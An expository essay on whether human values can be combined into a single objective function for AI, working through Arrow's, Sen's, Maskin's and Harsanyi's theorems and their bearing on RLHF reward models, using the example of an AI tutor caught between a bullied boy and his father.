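# The case against aggregating human values into one objective function for AI

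## What it means to give an AI one objective function

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Many proposals in the field rely on a single objective function, a rule that assigns one number to every outcome or to every response a system could produce. Designers then build or train the system to make that number as large as possible. Because people value different things, a single number requires some way of combining their values. Critics argue that no procedure can do this acceptably, or that nobody should use one even if it could. They draw on moral philosophy, political theory and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, and many social choice theorists reply that a single objective is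 possible, that rationality requires one, or that any system that makes choices ends up with one anyway.

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor, and a fifteen-year-old tells the tutor that classmates are bullying him. The tutor could keep this to itself, keep quiet for now and urge him to talk to an adult, or tell his parents at once. The boy prefers these options in that order, and his father would rank them in reverse. Separate settings for each user won't help, because one act affects them both. If the tutor chooses by giving each option a numerical score, those scores include a judgment about how much the boy's wishes count against his father's.

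### From a ranking to a number

The boy's list of three options is a preference ordering. A utility function assigns numbers to one person's options, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for silence, urging and telling mean the same as scores of 100, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility function, the relative size of the gaps also has meaning, so we can ask whether the step from telling to urging matters more to the boy than the step from urging to silence.

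In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that cardinal utilities can be derived from a person's preferences if those preferences cover gambles and satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
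- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as one of its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place. (This is a condition on one person's view of gambles. It has nothing to do with the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a condition on collective rankings.)

Anyone who satisfies all four conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, that is, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The person need not calculate anything or know that the function exists. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

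The proof is constructive, and the tutor's case can illustrate it. The boy's best option, silence, gets the value 1, and his worst, telling, gets 0. If he finds urging exactly as good as an 80 percent chance of silence and a 20 percent chance of telling, urging gets 0.8. For the father, telling gets 1 and silence 0, and urging might get 0.3. Adding the two sets of values gives silence 1, urging 1.1 and telling 1, so urging wins. But the father's unit was an arbitrary choice. Multiplying all his numbers by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, yet the totals become 1, 3.8 and 10, and the tutor should tell the parents. The four axioms don't favor either unit. Choosing between them requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains more, or is better off, than another.

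Many philosophers deny that even a single person must satisfy the completeness axiom to be rational, since rationality may constrain the judgments people hold without requiring them to have a judgment on everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in allowing gaps in a person's preferences, as long as the gaps could be filled without breaking the other requirements.

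Debates about AI also tend to conflate several claims about utility functions. A forum post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, distinguishes three: that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize a utility function, that utility functions are a useful model of actual human preferences, and that a given human with enough time to reflect would arrive at one. A person could accept all three and still doubt that a whole population has a utility function, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to one agent at a time.

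### Three things called aggregation

Combining many people's values into one number is called aggregation, but writers on alignment use the word for three different things.

An objective function can mean the target that an AI should serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states and rejects the view that an AI aligned with several people should act to satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. On this view, the tutor itself would weigh the boy's preferences against his father's whenever they disagree.

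Aggregation can also mean the procedure that merges training data. The company behind the tutor may have asked many people which of two replies is better, then used training to turn their answers into one set of scores. The tutor itself need not aim to serve anybody's aggregate preferences, because the weighing took place before any pupil used it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the people giving the answers really disagree, fitting the scores is more than statistical estimation: it also fixes tradeoffs between their values.

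The word can also refer to the standard by which outsiders judge the results. An inspector might survey the families after a year and average their satisfaction. That average would be an aggregate even if the tutor had followed a simple rule all along, such as keeping every confidence unless a child is in danger.

An argument against one of these may not apply to the others. Proof that a training procedure violates a fairness condition would not show that total welfare is a bad measure. Someone who thinks a powerful machine must never pursue total welfare may have no objection to an economist measuring it. Good properties can also be lost from one stage to the next. Halpern and colleagues warn that a set of scores may meet every condition one could want of a fair aggregate while the system trained on those scores does not.

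### Where a single objective appears

The most ambitious proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we would like to be. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity and extrapolates much further. The AI then acts where it finds strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes and no strong disagreement against it.

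Yudkowsky allows that a firm wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a slight and muddled preference of 60 percent, so his proposal is not a majority vote. He also wants it to be easier to block an action than to license one. If the extrapolation gets too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down. The objective therefore deliberately leaves some questions unanswered. Whether people who knew more would in fact agree is a separate dispute. But wherever the AI does find an answer, it has compared how strongly different people want things, which requires some common measure of strength.

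Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, distrusts fixed objectives. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that designers will almost never specify what people want completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a faulty specification could do catastrophic harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

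A toy example in the slides of a talk by Russell (2019) shows how the learning would work. A woman values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51. A robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. It watches her make two items, then makes her 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, worth $1.02, the robot infers that she favors staples and makes 90 of them, bringing her total to $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents to show the robot that she hardly cares which she gets. It then makes 50 of each, and her total comes to $51.00.

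A robot serving one person has only one utility function to discover, but a machine serving many people also needs weights to combine their utilities. Russell's slides use Harsanyi's theorem, which yields a weighted sum of individual utilities under certain conditions. For people with different beliefs about the future, the slides cite a later result in which the weights depend on whose predictions come true.

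Russell denies that any of this puts one set of values into a machine. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, had objected that humanity has no single conception of the good life to align anything with. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels prints Russell's reply that a machine could learn a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth. If it then maximized the sum of everyone's utilities, it would act on communitarian preferences when its action affected only communitarians, and on individualist ones when it affected only individualists. Russell says that actions affecting both groups would require tradeoffs, whether an AI, the United Nations or God made the choice.

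That is a fair answer to the charge of uniformity, but the machine still has a single objective function. It combines billions of models into one sum, so the conflict between the boy and his father becomes a question of how much weight to give each of them. The machine's uncertainty does not change this. Russell notes that uncertainty which no further evidence could resolve averages out into one definite objective, so his design is distinctive because the machine keeps receiving evidence from people while it runs. He considers how to weigh different people an open problem, and mentions the preferences of evil individuals, the wish to have more than one's neighbors, and interpersonal comparison.

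Both of these are designs for future machines. Developers of today's language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the main strategy of the leading companies. Standard RLHF has three steps.

1. People compare responses. The developer shows a rater two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better, and repeats this over many prompts and raters.
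2. The developer fits a reward model, a network trained on these comparisons to give each response a single score. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z at 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as they can.
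3. The developer optimizes against the reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before.

Nobody in this sequence has to decide how much a son's wish for secrecy counts against a father's wish to know, but the scores determine it anyway. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Conitzer and colleagues raise three questions that this leaves undecided: who the raters are, what criteria they use, and how the developer combines their answers.

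A developer can replace some of the raters with a constitution, a written list of principles. In the version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, a second language model compares two responses using some of the principles, and its judgments become training data for the reward model. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and the system still needs a way to resolve conflicts between them, such as when "respect confidences" conflicts with "protect children". The researchers who introduced the method said they had picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a constitution moves the problem of aggregation up one level.

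### Three claims against it

The case against a single objective consists of three claims, and each would establish something different if it were true.

One argument against aggregation is that every rule for turning a profile (the list of everyone's preferences over the same options) into a collective ranking violates some condition that a fair or sensible rule should meet. The best-known result of this kind is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. If the argument is right, a designer must give up at least one of the conditions and should be able to defend the loss. How serious the loss is depends on the conditions and on what information the rule can use. A theorem about rules that use only rankings does not automatically apply to rules that also use strengths of preference.

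Another claim is that even one person's values do not fit on one scale. The father may care about both his son's safety and his son's trust, but have no rate at which he would exchange one for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to utility functions because they neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If the objection is sound and leaves some of the father's options unranked, completeness fails for him, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem no longer supplies the numbers that a sum over people would need. He could still choose, as people in his position do all the time. The objection is also hard to combine with Arrow's theorem, which requires the collective ranking to be complete. Anyone who thinks that values themselves leave gaps has little reason to insist on that requirement.

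The remaining claim, which no theorem could settle, is that nobody may impose the result. Even if engineers had the correct formula, they might have no right to build a system that acts on it over the objections of the people it governs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate standards for each role that an AI fills, so an AI tutor would follow norms for tutors rather than a formula for humanity. If the claim is true, it restricts what anyone may do with an aggregate but leaves open whether a good one exists. The inspector could still average survey answers. How much the claim matters also depends on how powerful the system is. Parents who dislike the tutor can press the school to replace it, but people who dislike a superintelligence's decision may have no way to contest it.

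## Arrow's theorem and what it rules out

Suppose a developer shows 23 raters three replies to the same prompt, A, B and C, and asks each rater to rank them. Conitzer and colleagues use the following set of rankings to show how much the result depends on the counting method.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
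| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality voting counts only first places, so B wins with nine votes to A's eight and C's six. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, so here a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. C is removed, four of its ballots go to A and two go to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.

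Comparing the replies two at a time doesn't produce an overall winner. Twelve of the 23 raters prefer A to B, thirteen prefer B to C, and fifteen prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the developer holds the votes one after another, their order determines the winner. If A faces B first, A wins that vote and then loses to C, so C wins overall. Starting with B against C leads to A winning, and starting with A against C leads to B winning.

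An objective function cannot contain a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A developer who wants one score for each reply must therefore overrule at least one of these majorities. The ranked pairs method overrules the narrowest, the one-vote majority for A over B, and ranks the replies B, C, A.

### Five conditions

Unlike earlier writers on voting, the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a rule should arguably meet and asked which rules meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now-standard form.

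- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every possible profile of individual rankings, as long as each ranking is complete and transitive. Ties are allowed.
- Collective ordering: the result is itself a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the two collective rankings also agree on x against y.
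- No dictator: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else prefers.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting violates the ordering condition, as the 23 raters show. The Borda count violates independence. Suppose two of the nine raters who rank the replies B, C, A switch to B, A, C. No rater has changed their ranking of B relative to C, but C falls from 25 points to 23, and B takes the lead with 24.

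Independence is the least obvious of the conditions, and one reason to require it is to prevent spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, illustrates this with an invented electorate based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins a plurality vote with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have had 60 percent of the first places, and almost any sensible rule would have ranked him above Trump. Every voter ranks Kasich and Trump in the same order in both cases, so a rule that satisfies independence and puts Kasich above Trump in the second case must also do so in the first.

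### Why the conditions conflict

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved the theorem using the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive for A over B if A ranks above B in the collective ranking whenever all the group's members prefer A to B, whatever anyone else prefers.

Suppose a group is decisive for A over B, and its members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else puts B above C and places A anywhere. The social ranking then has A above B because the group is decisive, B above C by unanimity, and therefore A above C by transitivity. But only the group's members had to prefer A to C. By independence, the social ranking of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two options, so the group is decisive for A over C as well. Repeating the argument, with the third option sometimes at the top instead of the bottom, shows that the group is decisive for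 every pair.

A decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose everyone in the first part ranks A above both B and C, and everyone in the second ranks B below both A and C. The whole group prefers A to B, so A comes out above B. If A also comes out above C in every such case, the first part is decisive for A over C, because nobody else had to prefer A to C. If A does not always come out above C, then in some case C ranks at least as high as A, and therefore above B. Only the second part had to prefer C to B, so it is decisive for C over B. Either way, a smaller group is decisive for one pair and therefore, by the earlier argument, for every pair.

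Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Because the population is finite, repeatedly splitting it and keeping the decisive part ends with one person who is decisive for every pair of alternatives, which makes that person a dictator.

The proof also shows what a designer could gain by not requiring ties to be transitive. Piggins (2017) points out in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that the spread of power from one pair to all pairs only requires strict preferences to be transitive, whereas the splitting argument requires ties to be transitive too. A rule that allows intransitive ties can therefore avoid a dictator, but the gain is small. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every such rule has an oligarchy, a group whose shared preferences always prevail and whose members can each veto any preference that goes against their own. If the oligarchy consists of the bullied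 boy and his father, who rank the AI tutor's three options in opposite orders, all three count as tied. An objective function cannot allow intransitive ties, because two options that each have the same score as a third have the same score as each other.

### Ruling out some preferences

Arrow's proof relies on profiles in which people disagree in particular ways. If those profiles never occur, a rule doesn't have to handle them, and the other conditions may become compatible.

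Duncan Black found the best-known case in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit on a line where each person has a favorite point and likes options less the farther they lie from it on either side. The tutor's options fit on such a line, with the boy's favorite at one end, his father's at the other, and urging the boy to talk to an adult in the middle. If a teacher who prefers urging also votes, urging beats each of the other options by two votes to one. Black showed that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences on one line, majority voting always produces a ranking, and its top option is the median voter's favorite. With an even number, ties can make the result intransitive, but a designer can fix that by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking.

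If preferences over three options are single-peaked, no rater ranks the middle option last. Of the 23 raters, eleven ranked A last, eight ranked B last and four ranked C last, so their preferences are not single-peaked under any ordering of the options.

How much this helps an AI developer depends on the subject. People who care about only one feature of a reply, such as how cautious it is, may well have single-peaked preferences even if they disagree about how much caution is best. But replies also differ in accuracy, tone and political slant, and raters who care about different features have no single line along which to order the replies. Discussion might bring them closer to sharing one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect. It also notes that a typical proof of Arrow's theorem needs only three options that people could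 rank in any way. A developer would therefore need a restriction that holds on every subject where the rule must work, including the most divisive ones.

### Weakening independence

According to Conitzer and colleagues, the work since Arrow shows that, in general, a rule based on rankings must relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has argued that the word "irrelevant" in the condition's name misleads people about what they would lose by relaxing independence. In the American presidential election of 2000, opinions about Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but Arrow's condition also excludes their opinions about Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Defenders of independence reply that rules without it are open to strategic voting, but a rule that people might abuse could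 still be the right one for honest ballots.

Maskin argues that independence is stronger than it needs to be to stop spoilers, and he replaces it with a weaker condition. Under this condition, two profiles must give the same collective ranking of x and y if each person ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles and has the same number of options between them in both. No voter in the example above ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so the weaker condition still forbids the result that plurality voting produced. It allows the change in the Borda count among the 23 raters, because the two raters who changed their minds moved A between B and C.

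The options a person ranks between two others may reveal how strongly the person prefers one of those two to the other. An observer might know only that a voter assigns some utilities to three options, x, y and z, and consider every way of matching utilities to options equally likely. The utility gap between x and y covers the full range of the three utilities if the voter ranks z between them, but only part of that range if z ranks above or below both. The observer can therefore infer from rankings alone that the voter's preference between x and y is stronger, on average, when z lies between them.

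Maskin then proves a possibility result. He adds these conditions to the modified independence condition and unrestricted domain:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which ranking.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Positive responsiveness: an option that rises relative to another in people's rankings does not fall relative to it collectively, and if the two had tied, it now comes out ahead.
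- Ranking consistency: if separate groups each arrive at the same collective ranking, without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first for the groups combined.
- Continuity: small changes in the proportions of voters do not make the collective ranking jump from one strict preference to the opposite without passing through a tie.

The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies them all.

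A special case shows where Borda's points come from. Let a third of the voters rank three options x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. If a rule put x above y, neutrality would require it to put y above z and z above x, because renaming x as y, y as z, and z as x only changes which voters hold which ranking. That would be a cycle, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters rank x one place above y, and the other third rank y two places above x. For the two sides to balance, a two-place lead must count twice as much as a one-place lead, as it does in the Borda count.

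Maskin's theorem applies only to infinite populations in which voters have no ties in their rankings, and it concerns complete collective rankings rather than winners. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite populations by adding a further axiom.

The result also depends on more than the modified independence condition. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three candidates that meet this condition and most of the others but fail ranking consistency, and these rules are far from the Borda count. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken independence in another way and, with five further axioms, arrive at a different method. Relaxing independence therefore makes fair rules possible, but people can still disagree about how to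 relax it.

The Borda count also has drawbacks. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55 percent rank them y, x, z. A majority prefers y to x, but x wins by 145 points to 110 for every hundred voters, because the minority ranks x two places above y while the majority ranks y only one place above x. Whether a two-place gap reflects a stronger preference depends on what else is on the list. In an election the candidates decide whether to stand, but an AI developer usually generates the replies that raters compare. Under the Borda count, adding replies that some raters rank between two others can change which of the two wins.

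### Choosing a winner or drawing lots

Arrow asked for a ranking of all the options, whereas a chatbot sends only one reply. Asking only for a winner doesn't remove the difficulty, since Conitzer and colleagues point to a similar theorem for rules that select a single option or a set of acceptable ones. And a developer who trains a system to maximize a score has ranked every reply anyway. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group is not a person and need not have rational preferences, which helps opponents of a single objective more than its defenders. Arrow later answered that without a transitive ranking, a group's choice can depend on the path taken to reach it, as it does when the 23 raters vote in sequence.

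Another possibility is to choose by lot. The simplest lottery picks one of the 23 raters at random and sends that rater's favorite reply, so B has nine chances in 23, A has eight and C has six. Every rater has the same influence, and a reply that everyone ranks below some other reply has no chance. More refined lotteries, such as maximal lotteries, use the sizes of the majorities. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models already respond with some randomness, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. They also suggest listing several answers in one reply.

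Lotteries suit questions that many users ask, because over thousands of conversations each view gets its share of the replies. They help less with the boy and his father, who face one decision, since the tutor either tells the parents or doesn't. Lotteries also fit poorly with giving each reply a single score, because a system that maximizes its expected score will randomize only among replies that tie for the highest score. A developer who wants a fair lottery must score the lottery itself or add a term to the objective that rewards variety.

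### Asking for more than rankings

Arrow's framework lets people submit only rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about how strong preferences are. But people can express more than a ranking without putting a number on their utility, for example by grading each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible".

With an odd number of raters, a developer could then rank replies by their median grade. Grades of good, acceptable and terrible, for example, have a median of acceptable. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It satisfies independence because a reply's median depends only on its own grades, and it cannot cycle because the grades are ordered. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a more detailed voting method on this idea. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem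 does not cover voting of this kind.

Grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. If one rater's "good" is another's "acceptable", and such differences can be of any size, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. A developer can train raters to use a common scale for spelling mistakes or factual errors, but it is harder to see how the same training would work for judging whether a teenager's secret matters more than a parent's worry.

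Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when numerical utilities measure how strong each person's preferences are, unless those utilities can be compared between people. Someone who thinks such comparisons make sense can accept Arrow's proof and still reject it as an objection to maximizing welfare.

Giving the rule more facts about the options themselves, such as who is poor or which rights are at stake, helps less because Arrow's conditions already permit this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that ranks a transfer from Peter to Paul above no transfer when Peter is rich and Paul is poor, but reverses that ranking when Peter is poor and Paul is rich, although the pattern of their preferences is the same in both cases. Independence allows the difference because these are different pairs of options. But the theorem still applies to such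 rules, so the extra facts do not make the five conditions compatible.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen showed in 1970 that even a very small amount of individual liberty can conflict with unanimity, which may look like the safest of Arrow's conditions because it applies only when everybody agrees.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. Either Prude reads it, Lewd does, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, since it might do him good, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

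Suppose each person may decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude would choose not to read it, so society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd would choose to read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and respecting that shared preference makes society's ranking circular. Whichever option society chooses, it either overrides someone's decision about his own reading or rejects an option that both prefer.

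Sen's theorem generalizes the example. No rule can choose an option for every possible profile while respecting unanimity and giving each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. The proof uses neither independence nor a transitive collective ranking, so Maskin's weaker version of independence doesn't help. Grades and comparable utilities don't help either, because the three rankings of the pairs conflict however strong the preferences are.

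The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. One response is to disregard preferences about other people's private affairs. The two men's unanimous preference then no longer counts, but somebody has to decide which affairs are private, and people would disagree about which of a fifteen-year-old's affairs are private from his parents. A utilitarian can instead let Prude read the book, since both men prefer that to Lewd reading it. To a utilitarian, rights are valuable because they usually make people better off, and here they do not. Sen took the example as a reason to doubt that unanimous preferences should always prevail.

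### From voting theory to RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF, treating raters as voters and stretches of conversation as the options. Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule satisfying unanimity, independence and transitivity gives one rater all the power. Sen's theorem implies that a democratically trained model cannot respect the private preferences of more than one person. Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" and recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups or tasks.

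Much of Arrow's setting carries over. Developers have a finite number of raters and far more than three possible replies, and they can't know in advance what the raters will prefer. The reward model scores every reply, so its output is complete and transitive. But independence fails, because training fits one set of scores to all the comparisons together, so how A scores relative to B can depend on how each did against C. Standard RLHF has therefore already given up independence, the condition that most social choice theorists would give up. According to An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, training objectives of this kind can even amount to the Borda count when their designers intended no particular voting rule.

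Treating raters equally is easy, but it leaves too many rules to choose from. Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff all treat the 23 raters equally. Mishra also describes Arrow's result as showing that no unique rule can train an AI while treating every rater equally, but the theorem does not show this.

The argument from Sen has a different problem, which is that its example does not produce Sen's paradox. Mishra imagines two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is complicated. Rater A prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". Rater B prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". Giving each rater a say leads Mishra to rank "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". This ranking is consistent, and it respects the only preference the raters share, "complicated"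 over "fascist". To reproduce the paradox, B would have to prefer "fascist" to "not fascist" and both to "complicated", which contradicts the preferences Mishra gives B. Sen's theorem remains true, but the example does not show that it applies to RLHF.

A model could also give each user a different reply, so that A and B read different statements. Preferences about one's own conversations then need not clash with anyone else's, and Sen's conflict returns only if A and B care what the other reads. People often do care, especially when the subject is politics or the reader is a child, so personal settings do not make the theorem irrelevant.

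Building models for particular groups does not avoid Arrow's theorem either, because the theorem applies to any group of two or more people with at least three options. A smaller group helps only if its members' preferences are similar enough to rule out the combinations of preferences that cause the problem. A model for one school, for example, would still have to account for the preferences of both the boy and his father.

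Even if its premises hold, Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule meets all five conditions. To conclude that no rule is acceptable, one must also show that an acceptable rule has to meet every condition. The political scientist William Riker came close to that conclusion when he argued that the theorem makes the idea of government by the will of the people incoherent. Arrow called his conditions value judgments and recognized that meeting all of them is sometimes undesirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has said in defense of independence in particular. Anyone who rejects all single objective functions on grounds like these, as the computer scientist Peter Eckersley did using related theorems about populations, also needs to defend the conditions.

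Social choice theorists instead argue that, since no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, a designer should choose which to give up and be able to explain why. An and Du propose using conditions such as anonymity first as specifications for a trained system and then as a checklist for auditing it. A developer who follows this advice might keep anonymity and unanimity, give up independence, and test whether adding near-copies of a reply changes the scores.

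This answers the claim that fair aggregation is impossible, but it leaves the developer with a good deal of power. The 23 raters' rankings support A, B or C depending on the rule, so a developer who knows the rankings can choose the rule that produces the reply it wants. Voting on which rule to use would also require a voting rule. Mishra's recommendation that developers publish their rules therefore makes sense even if fair aggregation is possible, because users who don't know the rule can't tell how much of a model's behavior comes from the raters and how much from the method of counting.

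## Harsanyi's theorem and the comparison of welfare between people

When the AI tutor adds the boy's utility to his father's, it uses one of many possible formulas. It could instead multiply the two numbers or use only the lower one. By the 1950s economists had found no sound way to measure welfare and add it up, and Abram Bergson had recommended that people choose whatever formula fits their own ethical judgments. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that the choice is much narrower. If the tutor is rational in the standard sense and respects unanimous preferences, its objective function has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is the strongest argument for a single objective, because none of its premises is about total welfare.

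### The theorem

Applied to an AI, Harsanyi's theorem has four conditions.

- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The AI's own preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- The people and the AI agree on the probability of every outcome.
- The AI respects unanimity in a slightly strengthened form. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does the AI, and if at least one of them also prefers x, the AI prefers x.

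The AI's utility for any option then equals w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where u₁ is the first person's utility for that option and w₁ is a positive weight that is the same for every option.

The tutor's case shows why. The boy's utilities for silence, urging and telling are 1, 0.8 and 0, and his father's are 0, 0.3 and 1. Now add a blunder in which the tutor tells a gossiping classmate. Suppose the boy finds this exactly as bad as telling his parents, and his father finds it exactly as bad as silence, so both give it 0. Compare two gambles:

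- a coin toss between urging and the blunder
- a 40 percent chance of silence, a 15 percent chance of telling and a 45 percent chance of the blunder

The boy's expected utility is 0.4 for either gamble, and his father's is 0.15. Both are indifferent, so the tutor must be indifferent too. We can set the tutor's own utility at 0 for the blunder and call it w₁ for silence and w₂ for telling. Since the tutor satisfies the axioms, its expected utility must be the same for both gambles. This is half its utility for urging in the first gamble and 0.4w₁ + 0.15w₂ in the second, so its utility for urging must be 0.8w₁ + 0.3w₂, which is the boy's utility times w₁ plus his father's times w₂. A similar pair of gambles exists for any other option, so the two weights determine the tutor's utility for every option. The boy prefers silence to the blunder and his father is indifferent, so the tutor must prefer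 silence, which makes w₁ positive. The same reasoning applied to telling makes w₂ positive.

The result is fairly robust. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies it to the reward functions of AI agents and assumes only that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. This still gives a weighted sum, although the weights can be zero or negative. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a decision maker who violates unanimity only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

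Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because Arrow asked for a rule that covers every profile of preferences, whereas Harsanyi took one profile as given. He showed what form the tutor's objective takes for this boy and this father, but not how the weights should change if their preferences changed. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that the impossibility returns for a general rule. Even if everyone's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, no rule can produce group preferences that also satisfy them while respecting unanimity, treating people alike and ranking options without regard to other options.

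For a given group of people, though, the theorem implies that an AI that doesn't maximize a weighted sum of their utilities must either violate the axioms or sometimes reject what everyone prefers. Critics of a single objective therefore have to say which condition is wrong, or show that the conclusion means less than it seems to.

### An argument for equal weights

The theorem allows any positive weights, so a tutor that counts the father a million times as much as the boy would satisfy it. Harsanyi argued separately for counting people equally. In that argument, an observer must choose what the tutor does without knowing whether she will be the boy or his father. She has an equal chance of being either, and she will have that person's tastes as well as his circumstances. If she maximizes expected utility, she ranks the options by the average of the two utilities, which is 0.5 for silence,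 0.55 for urging and 0.5 for telling. For a fixed group of people, ranking by the sum gives the same result.

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he thought they would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst-off person does best. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, traces the difference to decision theory, since Harsanyi's observer uses the standard theory and Rawls's uses a highly unusual one. An observer who follows maximin ignores probabilities, so she would give up a large gain for almost everyone to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of being slightly worse off. That is hard to defend as a general way of making decisions.

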